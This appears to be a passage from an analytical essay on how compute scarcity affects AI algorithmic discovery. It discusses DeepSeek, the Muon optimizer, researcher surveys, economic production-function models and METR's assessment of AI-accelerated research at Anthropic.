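DeepSeek's other methods are harder to attribute to the export controls. Latent attention compresses a model's stored keys and values to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Shazeer had already introduced multi-query attention to shrink the same data in 2019 at Google, which had no shortage of chips. DeepSeek also trained V3 with 8-bit numbers, which save memory and time. No open model of that size had been trained this way before, but Nvidia's software already supported the format and other groups had published methods for it.

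The most original idea in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is probably its method for balancing the load among experts. Routers tend to overload a few experts and underuse the rest. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the number goes down a little if the expert was overloaded and up a little if it was underused. Everyone who trains such models has to deal with uneven loads, whether or not export controls apply to them.

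DeepSeek was short of compute only by the standards of the largest American companies. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022, before the US export controls, according to CSIS. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind latent attention used 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 A100s could finish in about a day and a half at 40 percent of their peak speed. V3's final training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, over 1,600 times as much as GPT-2's. The V3 report puts the training cost at $5.576 million and states that this excludes earlier research and test runs.

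Zhao, Deng and colleagues say they tried each technique on small models first, to avoid the cost of testing everything at full size. But the test models for 8-bit training were still large, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. So DeepSeek's success is decent evidence for Barnett's view that export controls won't do much to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, but we can learn very little from it about what people can discover with eight chips.

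### Whether scarcity speeds up discovery or only redirects it

CSIS objects that every leading laboratory was already working on efficiency, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with it before the controls existed. It also asks how much further Chinese laboratories would have got with more chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

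RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) likewise calls the claim that controls backfire "flawed". The same commentary, which The Wire China also carried, grants that scarcity may encourage efficient methods but points out that it limits experiments as well. If having less compute really led to better innovation, it argues, startups with little compute should be ahead. I don't find

 that last step convincing, since such startups usually lack staff and money too. The effect of scarcity could easily be greatest for a strong team with slightly too few chips.

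Scarce compute may change what researchers work on. The Internet Governance Project (2025) quotes a researcher who had worked in laboratories in both the United States and China. According to this researcher, American laboratories concentrate on scaling, while Chinese ones have turned towards getting more out of each chip. This is one person's impression, and it concerns the direction of research rather than its speed.

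The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot, another Chinese company, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing abroad. Z.AI did release a smaller model with a new design in November, and the company says it matches models three or four times its size. The shortage of computing power that delayed the flagship may also have encouraged the new design.

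But part of Z.AI's delay comes from American companies getting better at preventing distillation of their models, not from chips. Some of the apparent efficiency under scarcity had relied on those models.

Chinese laboratories were also not all equally short of chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) examined the published weights of recent models for traces of the hardware used to create them. The traces in DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 match Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Those in DeepSeek-V3 and the latest readable Z.AI models match the older generation that includes the H800. The Blackwell traces therefore count against citing DeepSeek-V4 as a product of scarcity.

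### Muon, a method from a contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, is a better test of what people can find with little compute. Everyone uses eight H100s, which is also Barnett's hardware cap. *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Srivastava, 2025) describes how the record fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes. By June 2026, it was 77 seconds (Wang, 2026).

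The contest produced Muon, an optimizer that Jordan (2024), in *Muon*, presented on a blog. Most optimizers adjust each weight separately. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a table, or matrix, and works on the whole matrix at once. The proposed change to a matrix usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in many others, and Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. It does this by repeating a short calculation five times, which turns a direction's strength s into

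3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Directions that start with strengths of 1 and 0.01 both end at about 0.70, so rare but useful patterns can affect the weights much sooner.

Muon cut the contest's record time by a factor of 1.35, according to Muon's PyPI page. It was later used to train far larger models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). The paper also cites a finding that Muon needs half the compute of AdamW, the previous standard.

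The speedrun alone would have led to the wrong choice about weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's weights. Srivastava reports that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good in the speedrun, but Moonshot found that some weights grew too large in long runs without it. *MuonAll* (2025) describes the larger test, in which Moonshot trained a model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens. That comes to about 10^23 FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much as one of the original 45-minute runs.

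The size of Muon's advantage is also in dispute. A comparison of ten optimizers, summarized in Feedbagel's *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Optimizers Reveals Limited Speedup Over AdamW*, found that the gain shrank to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters, and attributed higher estimates partly to poor tuning of the older methods. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that Muon usually makes fast progress early in training and slows down later. Tests of how quickly an optimizer reaches a fixed loss may therefore favor Muon.

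Muon's central idea came from older mathematics for making matrices well behaved and depended little on large training runs. The speedrun that produced it depended on them more. Its contestants were improving a GPT-style Transformer, a design that people cared about because OpenAI had shown what it could do at scale. Many of the speedrun's other improvements also came from published work. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy in turn credits the speedrun with many of the improvements behind nanochat, which matches GPT-2 at low cost.

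Muon is hard to call a product of scarcity. The contestants had small machines by industry standards but plenty of compute for the experiments they wanted to run. On eight H100s at the 2026 rental price, a 45-minute run costs $9 and a 77-second run costs 26 cents. The contestants also had a fixed target, which made it obvious when an idea had worked.

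## Estimates of how fast discovery would go with more or less compute

To estimate how compute affects the pace of discovery, people have surveyed AI researchers and fitted equations to AI companies' spending. These estimates are needed because we can't infer what DeepSeek or the inventors of Muon would have found with ten times as much compute, or a tenth as much, just from the amount they used.

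### What researchers expect

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They asked how much faster AI would progress if all researchers had unlimited computing resources. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses. Of the participants, 51.2 percent expected the rate of progress to at least double.

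That is a modest effect for unlimited compute. Nearly half expected less than a doubling, presumably because they thought something else, such as ideas or data, would soon run short. With 164 responses, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so it is unclear from the survey whether most researchers expected at least a doubling.

The answers are also hard to interpret. "AI progress" includes larger models trained with known methods, so someone could expect a doubling without expecting any algorithm to arrive sooner. Taken literally, unlimited compute would let a program find a good network by trying every possible one. The question appeared on the same page as a chart of training compute doubling every 3.5 months, which may have reminded people how much compute had mattered. Over a quarter of the complete responses came from attendees of a conference on human-level AI, who expected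 AI to advance faster than the other respondents did.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, which asked about less compute instead of more. The survey, conducted in late 2023, covered 2,778 researchers, though most questions went to only some of them. It asked how much slower progress in AI capabilities would have been over the past decade if only half as much of an input had been available. The five inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding and progress in algorithms.

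Respondents thought that AI progress would have slowed the most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and the least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. But their estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together. Grace and colleagues write that this counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

Opinions about every input varied widely. So many people answered 0 or 100 percent that some may have misunderstood the question. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of outperforming humans in every occupation until 2116. Those two questions mean nearly the same thing, so researchers' answers to hypothetical questions evidently depend a lot on the wording.

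Compute may have ranked first partly because halving the decline in its price can reduce the compute available by more than half. If the price of computing falls sixteenfold in a decade, it halves four times. With half that decline, it would halve only twice, a fourfold fall, and researchers would get a quarter as much compute for their money. Halving researcher effort is a smaller cut, since half the effort remains.

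The list also treats algorithms and compute as separate inputs, so it has no clear place for the claim that compute leads to new algorithms. A respondent who believed that claim might have counted the lost algorithms under compute, while another counted them under algorithms. Still, in both this survey and the 2022 Georgetown survey, researchers saw compute as one important input among several.

### An equation for research

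Hanson's complaint in 1998 was that Moravec had no production function for research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, supply one from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, so dA/dt is how fast they improve. K is research compute and L is research labour, and F combines them into a single measure of research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, for example, doubling the effort makes algorithms improve only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, and if φ is above 1, it takes less. The constant θ sets the scale.

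For F they use a standard form with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. As σ approaches 0, the scarcer input alone determines research effort. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). When σ is above 1, compute can in principle replace researchers altogether.

The table shows how research effort would change under different values of σ if a laboratory kept the same researchers but had more or less compute. It sets today's compute, labour and research effort to 1 and uses invented, equal weights for compute and labour.

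| Research compute | Effort if σ = 0 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Double | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Ten times | 1.00 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| A hundred times | 1.00 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |

Unless σ is close to zero, its value matters little when compute is halved or doubled, but it matters enormously when compute increases a hundredfold. Brown and Fogelson's argument concerns increases at least that large, so it depends heavily on σ, and experience with ordinary budget changes is a poor guide here. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited compute would only double research effort, which is about where opinion divided in the 2018 survey.

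### Two estimates from the same four companies

Nobody can observe σ directly, so Whitfill and Wu infer it from the way companies divided their spending. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost should use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper. The more easily compute replaces labour, the further the company should shift:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

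where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If σ is 2, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per researcher by about 20 percent.

They fitted this equation to 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, although the years they list for the four companies add up to only 25. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

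Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and that compute is useful only for running them. It therefore replaces K with K/T, where T is training compute. This ratio is the number of frontier-size training runs that the research compute could support. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The elasticity can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

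An example with invented numbers shows how the same records can produce both results. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers and buys 100 units of compute, and a frontier-size experiment uses one unit. A few years later, a unit costs half as much, but a frontier-size experiment uses ten. The company still employs 100 researchers at the same pay, but now buys 1,000 units of compute.

If compute is counted in units, its price halved and the amount per researcher rose tenfold. This suggests that compute and researchers substitute for each other very easily, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3. If compute is instead counted in experiments, its price rose fivefold, but the company still ran one experiment per researcher. This suggests σ = 0, meaning that nothing can replace an experiment.

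The right way to count depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which is still disputed. Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the frontier size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments. But a fixed discount of this kind doesn't affect their estimate of σ, which would change only if researchers got better or worse at extrapolating over time.

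The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. By contrast, Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the estimates of σ, but any change in it over time does.

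The fixed ratio especially weakens the version based on experiments, because it means the number of frontier-size experiments never changes. After controlling for training compute, that regression can only measure how a company's headcount moved with wages and chip prices. It contains almost no information about how companies adjusted their experiments. Whitfill and Wu partly acknowledge this when they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

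The other inputs have problems too. The headcounts include operations and product staff, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and matching companies to chips took guesswork. Cause and effect may also run in both directions, as in the wider history of compute. The estimates are therefore too unreliable to cite as evidence that companies can do without large experiments (2.58) or that they can't (zero).

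### Why halving compute growth would halve progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* avoids the problem of substitution by leaving out labour. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The paper's main result is that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

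The derivation is short. The time horizon Y depends on training compute T multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. If the relationship is a power law, Y ∝ (A · T)^ε, the growth rates add up:

g_Y = ε · (g_A + g_T)

Algorithms improve by a simpler version of the production equation, in which experimental compute E is the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^φ · E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^(1−φ). That fraction stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so λ · g_E must equal (1 − φ) · g_A. Rearranging gives

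g_A = [λ / (1 − φ)] · g_E

If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, then

g_Y = ε · [1 + λ / (1 − φ)] · g

Everything that multiplies g is a constant, so halving g halves g_Y.

The result for algorithms depends on an assumption that the model does not test, which is that experimental compute is the only input to research. Under this assumption, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if compute keeps growing. It also implies that if compute had followed the same path ten years earlier, the algorithms would have been discovered ten years earlier too.

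The paper tests the power law by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same training methods. Across 30 data points, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the power law predicts, with some levelling off at the top. The test covers only known methods, so it provides no evidence about how people discover new ones.

An appendix adds labour to the model by setting research effort to E^0.33 · L^0.67, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. In this version, if λ / (1 − φ) is about 0.95, as estimated for OpenAI, and the company's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

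This looks like a small correction, but about three-quarters of the remaining effect comes from slower growth in training runs. For algorithms alone, the same numbers give

g_A = 0.95 · (0.33 · g_E + 0.67 · ln 1.6)

If compute grows fourfold a year, halving its growth rate means it only doubles each year, which cuts g_A by about 30 percent, from 0.73 to 0.52. On these figures, discovery is considerably less sensitive to compute than the headline result suggests. g_A does fall by half if companies slow their hiring along with their chip purchases, which the paper describes as plausible because the same investment pays for both.

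If OpenAI's spending projections hold, compute growth will slow after about 2028. The compute-only model then predicts that AI agents will succeed at month-long tasks half the time by 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continued.

### Algorithms that wait for larger machines

Cunningham and colleagues describe a very different way for compute to limit progress in their September 2026 paper. In an extreme version of scale-dependent improvement, they set

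capability = min(A, T) · T

where A is again the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 takes capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 has no effect, because the training runs are too small to benefit. If T then rises to 1,000, capability jumps to 1 million. Ten times the compute has produced a hundredfold gain because a better algorithm was already available.

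In this model, a shortage of compute makes algorithms less useful but no harder to find. A freeze on compute would eventually stop capabilities from improving, but people could keep discovering algorithms that nobody could yet use. In the compute-only model, a freeze slows discovery. The two models' predictions would differ most visibly when the freeze ended. If unused algorithms had accumulated, capabilities would leap as soon as training runs grew. Otherwise, laboratories would still have to do the research.

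Cunningham and colleagues doubt that researchers would build up such a stock, because people have little incentive to look for algorithms that need machines they don't expect to have, and they couldn't check whether the algorithms worked. The paper therefore suggests that today's algorithms may favour large runs because laboratories developed them while expanding their training runs. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might find methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

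Perhaps the most important objection to both models is that they describe algorithms with a single number, A, which can't capture how a shortage of compute might lead people to discover different algorithms. Those algorithms might be worse than the Transformer on large machines but better than anything we have on small ones.

### Anthropic's speed-up in 2026

AI systems can now do research work, which provides some evidence on what happens when research labour increases quickly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying this, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results.

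METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

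Taken at face value, this is hard to reconcile with the compute-only model, where progress can double only if compute growth doubles. It also implies much faster discovery. Suppose algorithms and training compute each contributed half of the earlier progress, roughly as the figures for OpenAI imply. If training compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour could at most double research effort. Labour would therefore have to replace compute more easily than a σ of 0.5 allows, unless experimental compute also increased.

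METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is not the same as experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experimental compute probably did increase, because a company whose researchers can suddenly try more ideas has a strong incentive to buy the compute to test them. The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

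labour^0.55 · (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and Anthropic also doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for 45 percent of the gain and labour for 55 percent. METR credits AI with 80 percent of the speed-up, and counting only the labour share of that leaves AI's own contribution at 44 percent. Without extra compute, AI would have had to multiply effective labour by 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, to double progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in their own productivity, but Cunningham and colleagues consider that figure very likely too high.

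Tadepalli's calculation describes what a sensible company would do, which may not be what Anthropic did. Public spending figures don't show whether it was. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, but that total includes chips that serve customers. Rapid spending growth also contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so only an increase in the growth rate could explain a speed-up.

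The credit is also hard to divide between AI and compute. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused the purchase, but the researchers still needed the chips. The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet it, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

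METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is only weak evidence that experiments need little compute, because a company that can keep buying chips may never run short of compute.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main measurement of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. At 1.4, the same arithmetic as before implies that algorithms improve only 1.8 times as fast, which is barely possible with σ at 0.5 if AI multiplied effective labour about tenfold. Outsiders can't examine the case in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most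 informative.

AI systems that do research also make labour and compute harder to separate, because a laboratory can now use the same chips to run an experiment or to run the AI that designs it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. It does in 49 percent of simulations. But the model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers and expressly leaves out compute for experiments, which is the opposite of the omission in the compute-only model. The result therefore doesn't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

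More AI labour doesn't guarantee more discoveries, even when experiments are cheap. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which AI agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, apparently because they ran short of good ideas before they ran short of compute. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed.

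### Experiments that would separate labour from compute

The most direct test would be for a laboratory to randomly assign research labour and experimental compute to its teams. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of human staff would cost less, though the results might not apply to people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would still be opinions, but managers can picture these changes much more easily than unlimited compute.

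A laboratory would learn more from a trial that gave a few teams ten times the compute than from one that gave many teams twice as much. In the table of elasticities, doubling compute multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.47 if σ is 2.58. Suppose that the rate of discovery is proportional to effort and that the natural logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure) among similar teams. By the formula used earlier for repeated training runs, telling the two elasticities apart would take about 430 teams with doubled compute and 430 without. With ten times the compute, effort would be multiplied by 1.82 or 4.61, and five teams with the extra compute and five without would be enough.

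The trial should also vary the size of the experiments. Two groups of teams could receive the same total number of FLOP, with one group using them for many small runs and the other for a few large runs. If the teams with large runs found better methods, that would support Whitfill and Wu's assumption that researchers need experiments near the frontier. The laboratory would have to test every team's methods at several sizes, including some larger than any team could use. Otherwise, the teams with large runs might do better only because their methods suited the size of the test.

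The laboratory could also vary which AI model each team may use, to separate the effect of AI's help from that of compute. Some teams would get the newest model with their old compute allowance, some would get the old model with a larger allowance, and others would get both or neither. If the newest model helped much more when a team also had extra compute, that would support Tadepalli's account of Anthropic.

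Such a trial would last for months and involve people who already work at a well-funded company. It could measure how compute improves the feedback from experiments, but the effects of new researchers and investment on discovery take years to appear and depend on people outside the company.

Publishing better records would be easier than running a trial. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how companies allocate their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. If the reports separated compute for experiments from compute for training and serving customers, and covered the period before October 2025, outsiders could check whether Anthropic's experimental compute began growing faster when its progress sped up.
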